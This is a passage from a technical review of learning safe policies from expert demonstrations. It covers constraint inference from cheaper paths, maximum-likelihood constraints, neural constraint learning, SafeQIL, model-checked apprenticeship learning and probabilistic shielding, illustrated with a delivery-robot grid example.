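Even with the right discount factor and dynamics, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. This is because a reward may consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a slight preference for one action. An expert with this reward behaves almost exactly like one with the opposite preference, so only a tiny difference in behaviour distinguishes them.

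All three results let the learner consider very large families of rewards. Limits on the weights exclude the huge numbers in these examples, and Skalse and Abate expect that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the restricted class. They also find that one parameter, the amount of randomness in the expert's choices, can be wrong without harming the ranking. But a consistent ranking doesn't ensure that the learner stays within a safety limit. In the earlier example, the learner ranked the actions consistently but broke the 75% limit once the entropy bonus shrank.

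Real experts depart from the standard models in other ways too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning the task, whereas earlier work on modelling human errors assumed a fixed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the algorithm still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the expert's.

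Feature matching and safe sets avoid most of this because neither requires inferring why the expert acted. For example, runs from a courier who is still learning give the feature expectations of a mixture of the courier's successive policies, and that mixture is safe in expectation if each policy was.

They do need the right discount factor. In its first recorded run, the robot is in the corridor at steps 1 and 2, so its discounted corridor time at γ = 0.9 is 1.71. A robot that enters at step 17 and never leaves scores 1.67, so it looks slightly safer. If the building's limit uses γ = 0.99, the first run scores 1.97 and the second scores 84.3.

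### When the average is safe and the run is not

Even with perfect features and dynamics, a policy that is safe in expectation can still have very bad runs. A mixture that stays in the corridor throughout 15% of its runs and avoids it on the rest has an average corridor time of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, the same as expert A's. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces milder versions of this problem. Under the mixture that matched A exactly, the robot hurried on 37.5% of runs, with an average corridor time of 4 on those runs.

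Safe sets have the same problem, since membership depends only on feature expectations. Even if every expert keeps every run below 2, the hull could still contain a policy with runs of 10. Replacing the mixture with a single randomised policy that has the same expected visits may not help, because the two behave identically if the robot chooses at the first step whether to enter the corridor and then stays where it is.

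An average partly limits extreme runs. Corridor time can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of runs with a corridor time of at least K is at most the expected time divided by K. With an expected time of 2, at most 20% of runs can reach 10 and at most half can reach 4, but every run might reach 2. The inequality can guarantee that at most 1% of runs reach 2 only if the expected time is 0.02 or less, but no policy in the hull of A, B and C has an expected time below B's 0.2.

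The designer could instead put a limit on the bad runs directly. One candidate is the conditional value at risk, here the average corridor time over the worst tenth of runs. Unfortunately, mixing two policies that meet such a limit can break it:

| Policy | Corridor time per run | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 2 | 2 |
| Erratic | 10 on 2% of runs, otherwise 0 | 2 |
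| Equal mixture of both | 10 on 1%, 2 on 50%, 0 on 49% | 2.8 |

In the mixture, the steady policy's runs of 2 replace the zeros that made up most of the erratic policy's worst tenth. The set of acceptable policies is therefore not convex, so the convex hull of experts who all respect this limit can contain policies that violate it.

A limit on the probability of a bad run does work. The probability that a run's corridor time exceeds 2 is an expectation, so a mixture's probability is the average of its component policies' probabilities. The designer can add a feature that is 1 if a run exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. If each expert exceeds 2 on at most 1% of runs, so does every policy whose extended feature expectations lie in the hull. A limit on the expected amount by which a run exceeds 2 works equally well for the same reason.

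These features make the problem harder to solve, because the state has to include the corridor time used so far. They also need more data if the limit on bad runs is strict, as with any rare failure.

When the limit on time in a bad state is zero, limiting the average is the same as limiting every single run, because time can't be negative. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* considers experts whose expected time in a set of failure states must be exactly zero. As with actions that no expert ever takes, a safe set built from such experts contains only policies that stay out of those states, provided one of the features is the time spent there. The robot's designer could use this to keep it out of an operating theatre, but would first have to identify the theatre as a place the robot must never go.

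## Can demonstrations reveal which states are unsafe?

If nobody has told the robot that the operating theatre is forbidden, the experts' routes may still reveal it. A driver who takes a long detour around a room probably has a reason. A learner that knows what the driver is trying to achieve can sometimes work out that the reason must be a prohibition. If it finds every forbidden state and never enters one, it is safe on every run and not just on average. (The grid example and uncited derivations below are again not in the papers.)

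### The cheaper path

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the learner knows the expert's objective, such as taking the shortest path. The learner also knows the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal of each task. An optimal expert takes the best path that is allowed. So if another path between the same start and goal does better on the objective and respects the dynamics and control limits, it must break a rule that the learner doesn't know.

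Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor with 12 cells:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The agent can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and its effort is the distance it travels. One expert goes from 5 to 8 through 2 and 3, travelling 2√2 + 1 ≈ 3.83. The straight route through 6 and 7 is only 3 long, and no other route is shorter than the expert's. At least one of cells 6 and 7 must therefore be unsafe, but the learner can't tell which. Another expert then drives from 2 to 10 through 6. This shows that 6 is safe, so 7 must be unsafe.

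Chou and colleagues automate this reasoning with an integer program. Each cell has a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, with two kinds of condition:

- The variables of the cells on each demonstrated path add up to 0.
- The variables of the cells on each cheaper path add up to at least 1.

The learner then sets each unvisited cell's variable to 0 in turn and uses a solver to check whether any assignment still meets all the conditions. If none does, the cell must be unsafe. In the example, this test proves only cell 7 unsafe. Cells 1, 4, 9, 11 and 12 could each be safe or unsafe, which leaves 32 possible unsafe sets.

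Their own example is a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where about 33.6 million unsafe sets are possible at the start. The table shows how many still fit after each demonstration:

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrated and cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. No task has a better path that goes through just one of those cells, so the learner can't tell which of the three sets is correct.

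### How much of the unsafe region the learner can find

A learner can list every cheaper path on a small grid, but a robot moving through continuous space has infinitely many. Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run:

1. Start from a path that takes less effort than the expert's.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of whole paths.
3. Move a random distance in that direction, staying among the cheaper paths that the dynamics and controls allow.
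4. Record the new path and return to step 2.

As the number of samples grows, their distribution approaches a uniform one over the set of lower-cost paths. With linear dynamics and quadratic effort, this set is an ellipsoid, and the sampler only has to solve a quadratic equation to find how far the path can move. In less regular problems, the sampler has to search for a permitted distance and needs more samples.

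The learner can infer little from a long path that scores better than the demonstration, because any state on that path could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch. If a better-scoring path differs from the demonstration at only one point, the new point must be unsafe.

This also limits which unsafe states the learner can identify. To identify a single state as unsafe, it must know that all the others on the path are safe, so the unsafe state is at most one step from a safe one. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most Δx per step, every state the learner can identify as unsafe with certainty lies within Δx of the unsafe region's boundary. As Δx approaches zero, the learner can identify only the boundary.

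Dividing the space into cells can extend the result to the interior. Every cell that the learner identifies as unsafe is truly unsafe if no cell contains both safe and unsafe points and the learner checks at least one point in every cell that a sampled path crosses. The experiments enforced only the first condition. Without the second, the learner can wrongly mark a safe cell as unsafe, though only within the distance that the robot could travel during the sampled stretch. This bound proved quite conservative in practice.

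What a demonstration reveals also depends on the objective. If the demonstrator minimizes path length, a straight demonstration reveals no unsafe states, because no path is shorter. Parts of an obstacle beside a long straight edge also stay hidden, because every shortcut there crosses several unsafe states. But a single demonstration was enough to recover the exact limit on terrain slope when the learner knew that safety depended only on slope.

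### From unsafe cells to safe routes

Without further knowledge, only the cells that an expert has visited are certain to be safe. Knowing some of the unsafe cells is not enough to guarantee a safe route, because a robot that avoids only cell 7 may still drive into cell 11, which could be just as dangerous.

Knowing the shape of the unsafe region can help show that states no expert has visited are safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes the constraint by a list of parameters and keeps every set of values that is consistent with the demonstrations. A state is certain to be safe if every remaining set makes it safe. Suppose the designer knows that the robot's unsafe region is a single rectangle. The rectangle must contain cell 7 but can't contain 3, 6 or 8, so it is either 7 alone or 7 and 11 together. Cells 1, 4,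 9 and 12 are then safe even though no expert has visited them. If the robot always moves exactly as intended, any route that avoids 7 and 11 is safe on every run.

This certificate depends on the experts' skill and on the learner knowing their objective, but neither is needed for the safe set built from several experts' feature expectations.

### Imperfect experts and matters of taste

Suppose an expert's effort may be up to 1 + δ times the minimum. The expert may then have missed a safe path that takes slightly less effort. To be cautious, Chou and colleagues use only paths whose effort is below the expert's divided by 1 + δ. In the robot's case, the argument about cells 6 and 7 still holds if δ is below about 0.28. With less skilled experts, the learner may find no usable paths.

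The alternative is to give each path that takes less effort than the demonstrated one a probability of being unsafe, and let the cells' variables take values between 0 and 1. Chou and colleagues did this for people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any path with less than 90% of the driver's effort as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability linearly to zero between 90% and 100%. This version has no guarantee, and its error was the highest in their experiments.

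The problem is harder when the expert cares about something that the assumed objective leaves out. If the first driver avoided cell 7 because it is noisy, the learner would still label the cell unsafe. The detour is 0.83 longer than the straight route, so any driver willing to travel at least that much farther to avoid the noise would take the same detour.

Longer detours can help distinguish a preference from a prohibition. If the driver still avoids cell 7 when the alternative is 20 units longer, the driver's dislike of the cell must be equivalent to at least 20 units of distance. A designer who is confident that no preference is that strong can conclude that the cell is forbidden. A single crossing by an expert known to be safe shows that the cell is allowed. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) assigns constraints different penalties instead of treating them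 all as absolute.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) relaxes the assumption of a known objective. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, under which any small change that would save effort on a locally optimal path must violate a constraint. A solver looks for constraints that satisfy these conditions under an uncertain objective, without sampling paths that take less effort. However, the method needs the dynamics as explicit equations. Uncertainty about the objective can also weaken the conclusions. If the driver may dislike cell 7 by an unknown amount, the learner can no longer be certain that the cell is unsafe.

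Mistaking an expert's preference for a safety constraint usually makes a learner too cautious, but it can also make the learner miss a real hazard. Suppose experts avoid cell 7 only because it is noisy, and the real hazard is cell 12, which no expert has visited. A learner that assumes the unsafe states form a single rectangle will place that rectangle over cell 7 to explain the detour, and then wrongly certify cell 12 as safe.

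### Choosing the most likely constraints

When many sets of unsafe states fit the demonstrations, a learner can choose the set that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry do this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using Ziebart and colleagues' model, in which a run's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Forbidding a state removes every run that visits it and makes the remaining runs more likely. The best constraint therefore removes the runs with the greatest total probability without removing any demonstration.

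Suppose the robot goes from cell 5 to cell 8 in exactly three moves and its reward is minus the distance. Of the seven possible routes, the straight one has a probability of 27.6% and the other six have 12.1% each. Forbidding cell 7 rules out routes with a combined probability of 51.7% and raises the probability of the expert's route from 12.1% to 25%. Forbidding cell 6 would have the same effect, but the other expert has shown that cell 6 is safe.

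The learner could then also forbid cell 11, which would raise the probability of the expert's route to 50%. But the only evidence against cell 11 is that the expert went the other way. Scobee and Sastry point out that, without restrictions on the possible constraints, the most likely answer is always to forbid everything the expert didn't do.

To avoid this, they forbid one state, action or feature at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next addition improves the fit too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted runs, and a threshold of 0.1 worked well in their tests. In the robot's case, forbidding cell 11 improves the fit by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the learner would forbid it after this one run. More data would help if the expert were indifferent between the routes, because half of all runs would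 then use cell 11, and the chance that ten runs all missed it would be only about 1 in 1,000. More data would not help if the expert habitually takes the upper route.

Scobee and Sastry prove that the first i constraints their method chooses remove at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This fraction is never less than 63%. The guarantee is about how well the constraints explain behaviour, so it does not establish that the resulting policy is safe. On a 9 by 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a forbidden diagonal move because experts had no reason to use it on that task. The inferred constraints would therefore not stop a robot from making that move on a later task that called for it.

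The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that explained how the paths changed. This is a good way to avoid mistaking stable preferences for constraints, since the first set of walks already reflects those preferences. The method found the central obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly added three others.

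The learner must know the reward and the transition probabilities, and the model is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome. Every demonstration must also be free of violations. If one driver crosses an unsafe cell, the method can't forbid that cell, even if all the other drivers avoid it.

### Learning constraints with neural networks

Listing constraints one by one is impractical for a robot with continuous states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same likelihood but trains a neural network to estimate how likely each state-action pair is to be permitted. Training alternates between improving a policy under the current constraints and updating the network to distinguish the expert's runs from the policy's. The method requires a known reward and an environment or simulator to practise in.

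*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) observes that methods of this kind have few guarantees of recovering the right constraint and may violate it during training. The network can also learn an expert's preference as a constraint. If experts avoid a rewarding state because they dislike it, the policy will visit that state more often than they do, and the network will learn to forbid it.

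Kim and colleagues explain why learning from a single task encourages excessive caution. A policy trained with an entropy bonus has some chance of visiting every reachable state, so forbidding all the states that the expert missed always helps to distinguish the policy from the expert. Experts on other tasks may visit some of those states, which indicates that the states are safe. Kim and colleagues found that using several tasks in this way works only if one network learns from all of them together. In their maze, training ten separate networks and combining the outputs did not recover the walls.

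The single-task bound on expected cost can also limit the chance that an individual run enters an unsafe state, provided the true cost is 1 in each unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, because the cost then counts visits to unsafe states. If the expert never enters an unsafe state, an error of 0.001 per step over a 100-step run gives the learner at most a 10% chance of entering one during that run. The theorem does not account for errors from having only finitely many demonstrations.

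The theorem doesn't require an optimal expert, so it still holds when the expert's choices partly reflect taste, but the learned constraint may still forbid harmless states on a new task. In one test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions. The learner did not recover the exact constraint, but its policy got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this kind of classifier to train a control barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a system inside a chosen set of states. If the classifier labels an unsafe state as safe, the barrier function may not keep the system out of it.

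### SafeQIL

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that doesn't try to recover the constraints. It addresses a weakness of methods that score a run by multiplying the scores of its steps. A run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 gets a total of 0.37, and a few doubtful steps can give an otherwise good run a low score.

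SafeQIL instead scores each step by its Q-value, the expected discounted reward from taking an action and then following the policy. A classifier estimates whether each state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and, in unfamiliar ones, a penalty that grows as the resemblance falls. Training also discourages the Q-value of an unfamiliar step from exceeding an estimate taken from a similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, but presumably should use the lowest cosine distance.) An agent in an unfamiliar state can still increase its expected reward by returning to familiar ones.

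The SafeQIL paper states a theorem that undemonstrated steps have lower values than demonstrated ones, but the theorem requires each state to be classified as either safe or unsafe. The algorithm uses probabilities instead, and the paper acknowledges that the inequality may then fail. Even a correct ranking of values would not ensure that the agent avoids unsafe states. The agent also learns by acting in the environment, so it can break the constraints during training. SafeQIL penalizes any unfamiliar state, whether the demonstrators avoided it because it was dangerous or simply because they preferred another.

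The tests used four simulated robot tasks. Human drivers supplied 40 demonstrations per task, all with zero cost. The table gives the average cost per episode, with SafeQIL's and the humans' rewards in the last two columns:

| Task | No constraints | ICRL, two settings | VICRL | GAIL | SafeQIL | SafeQIL reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 43–63 | 63 | 45 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
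| Drive in a circle | 392 | 34–178 | 5 | 34 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 146–222 | 35 | 98 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 179–203 | 56 | 88 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

ICRL is inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and VICRL is a variant that learns a probability distribution over constraints. SafeQIL had a lower cost on every task than an agent that ignored constraints, but no method matched the humans' cost of zero. On the last two tasks, SafeQIL's low costs came with negative rewards, so it was barely performing those tasks. The results are also noisy. Across three training runs on the button task, SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73, which was larger than the average cost.

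### Cheaper paths with learned dynamics

Zhang, Chou and Chiu bring back the cheaper-path argument for robots whose dynamics are unknown. The learner knows the reward and has only safe demonstrations, from which it fits a model of the dynamics. Their method, CF-KKT, then generates unsafe examples without running them on the robot:

1. Take a short stretch of a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's controls and predict the result with the learned model.
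3. Add up the predicted reward, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards.
4. Keep the altered stretch if its total exceeds that of the expert's own controls.
5. Train a network to mark the kept stretches as unsafe and the demonstrated states as safe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that any stretch that passes step 4 contains at least one unsafe step if the expert is globally optimal, the dynamics are exact and the estimate of future reward equals the most that any safe continuation could earn. They do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. The network also learns from the average over each stretch, so it can treat safe steps in that stretch as unsafe too.

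The estimate of future reward is another source of error. The proof treats a state with no safe way forward as infinitely bad, so a stretch that ends in such a state does not pass step 4. The practical estimate is based on the expert's own rewards and can't be used to identify these states. The network may then forbid them too, a tendency that *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes. The expert's tastes cause the original problem again, since a route through a harmless state the expert dislikes looks better than the expert's own route.

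When the designer knows the form of the constraint, Zhang and colleagues estimate its parameters from the KKT conditions and the learned dynamics. In two simulations, each with a different robot, the robot had to keep its position above −3. From a single demonstration, they estimated this limit as −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for the other. The second error is large but makes the robot more cautious. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on runs that may break the constraint, estimated −1.23 and −3.99. The −3.99 estimate would let the second robot go almost one unit past the limit.

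In four simulated mazes, the researchers did not give CF-KKT the form of the constraint. They planned routes with each learned map and measured the share of time steps spent in unsafe states:

| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

CF-KKT also had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five of the more complex simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, CF-KKT averaged 2.8 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. That rate would still not satisfy a rule that no run may ever enter an unsafe state. Even with the true map, at least one run entered an unsafe state in three of the four mazes, because the controller cut corners while following the planned route.

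## Can a written safety specification be enforced during learning?

Methods that infer unsafe states from demonstrations can miss some of them. A designer who can list the unsafe states has another option, which is to check each policy against a written rule and use the demonstrations only to teach the task. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, add such a check to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The reward is still unknown, but the learner needs the transition probabilities as well as the list of unsafe states. (The robot calculations and uncited derivations below are again not in the papers.)

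### A limit on the chance of harm

In Zhou and Li's main example, the chance of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps must be at most 20%. They write this in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for rules about the probabilities of events over time:

P≤0.2 [ true U≤64 unsafe ]

The U stands for "until". A run satisfies "a U≤64 b" if b becomes true within 64 steps and a holds at every step before that. Here a is "true", which always holds, so the rule depends only on whether a run reaches an unsafe cell within 64 steps. This makes it a joint chance constraint.

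*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as an exhaustive search through everything a model of a system can do. The search either confirms that the model meets a specification or produces a counterexample. The paper contrasts this with falsification, which only looks for failures, so finding none does not prove that the specification is met.

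With a probabilistic rule, the checker calculates a probability. Let rₙ(s) be the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps of state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise r₀(s) = 0, and for larger n

rₙ(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) rₙ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′

where T gives the transition probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot patrols beside the operating theatre and has a 0.5% chance of slipping inside at each step. Its risk over 64 steps is 1 − 0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 27.4%, so it breaks the 20% rule.

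A counterexample to this rule is a set of paths into unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than 20%. A minimal counterexample uses as few paths as possible, so it takes the most probable ones first. For the patrolling robot, these are the paths where it slips at step 1, step 2 and so on, and exceeding 20% takes 45 of them. Listing paths becomes slow when the limit is high, so Zhou and Li suggest using a lower limit for this calculation. At 5%, 11 paths would be enough. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses the smallest part of the model that contains the violation.

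### Learner, checker and counterexample

Zhou and Li's algorithm starts with a policy that already meets the rule, such as staying in the first cell. It keeps one list of policies that have passed the check and another of counterexamples from those that failed. In each round, it chooses reward weights w by solving

max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over π, π̃, c of w·[k(μ_E − μ(π)) + (1−k)(μ(π̃) − μ(c))]

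π and π̃ are policies that passed, c is a counterexample, and μ(c) denotes the feature expectations of its paths. The first term pulls the learner towards the expert, and the second pushes it away from the counterexamples. k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and k = 1 gives Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

The learner computes an optimal policy for w·φ(s), and the checker tests it:

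- If the policy passes and is within ε of the expert, the algorithm returns it.
- If the policy passes but is further away, it joins the list of safe policies. The current k becomes a floor, and k returns to 1.
- If the policy fails, its counterexample joins the other list, and k moves part of the way down to the floor (halfway in the experiments).

When a policy fails and k is within a tiny distance σ of its lower bound, the algorithm returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

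Suppose the delivery robot learns from expert A, at (6, 1.5), and must keep its chance of entering the corridor below 20%. It can park at (0, 0), take the detour at (5, 0) or hurry at (9, 4), and only hurrying breaks the rule. Let ε be 2, and to keep the arithmetic simple, give the counterexample the same feature expectations as the hurrying policy. Starting from the parked policy, the search goes as follows:

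| k | Reward weights before scaling | Optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 1.5) | Hurry | Fails |
| 0.5 | (−1.5, −1.25) | Park | Passes, 6.18 from A |
| 1 | (6, 1.5) | Hurry | Fails |
| 0.75 | (2.25, 0.125) | Hurry | Fails |
| 0.625 | (0.375, −0.5625) | Detour | Passes, 1.80 from A |

At k = 0.5, the counterexample outweighs the expert demonstrations, and the robot parks. At k = 0.625, the weights reward progress but penalise the corridor, so the robot takes the detour and the algorithm returns this policy.

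### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and Li prove that the returned policy meets the rule and is no further from the expert than the initial safe policy.

The first part holds because the algorithm returns only policies that have passed the check. For the second part, if the algorithm stops because a policy is within ε of the expert, that policy is either the initial one or closer to the expert than the initial one, which was more than ε away. If the algorithm stops because k has reached its lower limit, it returns the closest policy on the safe list. The initial policy is on that list, so the returned one can't be further from the expert.

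This proof doesn't depend on the counterexamples or on k. A learner that proposed random policies and checked each one would have the same guarantee. In the worst case, the algorithm returns the initial policy, which keeps the robot parked.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best safe policy. If a policy passes at k = 1, the floor rises to 1, and the next failure ends the search even if a smaller k would have led to a better policy. Zhou and Li also consider only deterministic policies. A simple improvement would be to return the mixture of safe policies closest to the expert. If each policy satisfies a limit on a probability, their mixture does too, so it would also meet the rule, and it would be at least as close to the expert as any single policy on the list.

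Zhou and Li prove that the search ends, but with their settings (σ = 10⁻⁵ and k moving halfway each time), their bound allows about 3.2 million rounds before the final phase, in which k stays at 1. They stopped their experiments after 50 rounds. On a grid of 4,096 cells, one round took about 57 seconds, including 23 for the model checker.

### Why the unchecked apprentice was so dangerous

The main example is an 8 by 8 grid in which the agent travels from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert follows the best policy for the true reward but still has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

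| Policy | Chance of entering an unsafe cell |
|---|---|
| Expert | 24.6% |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 82.6% |
| Checked, limit of 20% | 19.0% |
| Checked, limit of 5% | 4.2% |

The checked policies are safer than the expert, which is not a goal of matching alone. The grid's transition probabilities are known, so these are the policies' actual risks.

The experiment does not meet the conditions under which matching gives a certificate, so the 82.6% is weaker evidence against feature matching than it looks, even though the plain algorithm learned from 10,000 demonstrations that all avoided the unsafe cells. Zhou and Li attribute the result to the lack of negative examples, because the learned reward distinguished the goal but gave the unsafe cells values similar to those of their neighbours.

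The demonstrations can't be an ordinary sample of the expert's behaviour. An expert with a risk of 24.6% would enter an unsafe cell on about 2,460 of 10,000 runs. The chance of no such runs is 0.754¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹²²⁶. Either someone discarded the unsafe runs or the demonstrations came from a different process. If someone discarded them, the learner saw the average over clean runs, μ_clean, whereas the expert's true feature expectations are

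μ_E = 0.754 μ_clean + 0.246 μ_unsafe

where μ_unsafe is the average over the discarded runs. More demonstrations selected in the same way would not remove this error. There may also be no policy that matches μ_clean, because an agent can't choose to have only lucky slips.

This selection makes the expert look safer than it was, so it doesn't obviously explain why the apprentice was more dangerous. The choice of features is a better explanation. Each of the four features is a smooth function of the distance to one of the cells with the highest or lowest rewards, and none directly records whether a cell is unsafe. The chance of entering an unsafe cell is not a weighted sum of the features' discounted totals, so matching the expert's totals exactly would not guarantee the same level of risk. The features can still be useful, since the checked learner used them to build a reward whose optimal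 policy had a risk of 19.0%.

The tolerance is also very loose. Zhou and Li report using ε = 10 and γ = 0.99 in their experiments. Suppose the features had included one equal to 1 in unsafe cells and 0 elsewhere. A policy that spent the first ten steps of every run in unsafe cells would score 9.56 on that feature. This is below ε, so the policy would count as a match if its other features agreed with the demonstrations.

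With that extra feature, matching the demonstrations within a much smaller tolerance could have guaranteed the 20% limit. Any run that enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps adds at least 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.526 to the feature, so the risk is at most the feature expectation divided by 0.526. Demonstrations that avoid unsafe cells have a feature expectation of zero, so a policy whose feature expectations are within 0.105 of theirs would have a risk of at most 20%. That tolerance is about 95 times smaller than the paper's.

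Another problem is that the plain algorithm, as Zhou and Li describe it, outputs the optimal policy for the last set of weights, even if that policy isn't close to the expert's. The paper doesn't test these explanations separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the 82.6%.

### Balancing a pole and climbing a hill

Zhou and Li also tested the algorithm on two standard control tasks. In the first, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20° while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre on the same side. The learner had 2,000 demonstrations that kept the pole up for all 200 steps without entering an unsafe state.

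The last column below is not in the paper. It shows what a designer could achieve by mixing the plain apprentice with the safest policy, choosing the apprentice as often as the limit allows:

| Policy | Risk in the model | Average steps | Rounds | Steps from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apprentice | 49.1% | 165 | 2 | |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | | |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 | 104 |
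| Limit of 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 | 88 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 | 72 |
| Limit of 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 | 56 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 | 40 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 | 24 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall immediately, before the cart has moved far. Every checked policy does better than mixing, so the search achieves much more than the theorem guarantees. But it doesn't find the best policy for each limit. The policy it finds for the 10% limit also satisfies the 30% limit, and is safer and lasts longer than the one it finds for 30%.

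In the second task, a car has 66 steps to climb out of a valley, and it must first roll back and forth to build momentum. The rule limits its speed near both edges of the track. All 2,000 demonstrations stayed within the limit and took 40 steps on average.

| Policy | Risk in the model | Average steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apprentice | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | Fails | |
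| Limit of 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| Limit of 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| Limit of 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| Limit of 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| Limit of 20% | 4.9% | Fails | 40 |

The plain apprentice sped all the way up the left slope to gain energy, and after 50 rounds it had not matched the expert within the tolerance. With a limit of 20%, the car never reached the top in time.

Zhou and Li attribute the lost performance to a stricter limit leaving less room to manoeuvre. But if nobody selected the demonstrations for safety, 2,000 clean runs make a risk above about 0.15% implausible, which suggests that both tasks can be done well and safely. The lost performance would then come from the features, the search or the model of the task, and a better learner might avoid it.

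### When the model comes from data

The risks in these two tables come from checking the policies on a Markov decision process that Zhou and Li built from sampled data for each task. They measured the average steps in the original simulators but don't report how often the policies broke the rules there.

A small error in the model can matter over a long run. Suppose the model's next-state distributions are each within a variational distance v of the true ones. The true and modelled runs can be coupled so that they separate with probability at most v at each step, which means that over H steps

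|true risk − risk in the model| ≤ Hv

With v = 0.001 and 200 steps, the bound is 20 percentage points, so the pole-balancing policy with a modelled risk of 7.2% could have a true risk of up to 27.2%. A designer who knew v could subtract Hv from the limit given to the checker, but here that would rule out any limit below 20%.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a method that accounts for uncertainty about transition probabilities. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to give each probability an interval, so that with high confidence all the intervals contain the true values. It then calculates each action's risk under the worst probabilities in those intervals. A shield removes the actions whose risk is too high, and the learner improves its policy using the rest. The method requires a list of unsafe states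 and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It also assumes a known reward, but a designer could use the same intervals to check policies learned from demonstrations.

Narrow intervals require a lot of data. An 8 by 8 grid with five actions and up to five possible next cells per action has at most 1,600 transitions. With 1,000 observations of every state-action pair and 95% confidence overall, each interval still extends 7.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. In experiments on four benchmarks, Galesloot and colleagues found that the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved performance, especially when data were scarce.

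However, their shield measures only future risk from the current state. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise returns the robot to the same state, from which it could finish safely. A shield that tolerates 10% risk allows this action every time, but after 100 repetitions the chance of disaster is 63%. Zhou and Li's checker would detect this problem because it calculates the risk of the whole policy from the initial state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the estimated model, the shield and the policy together while the agent acts.

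### Experts who see more than the learner

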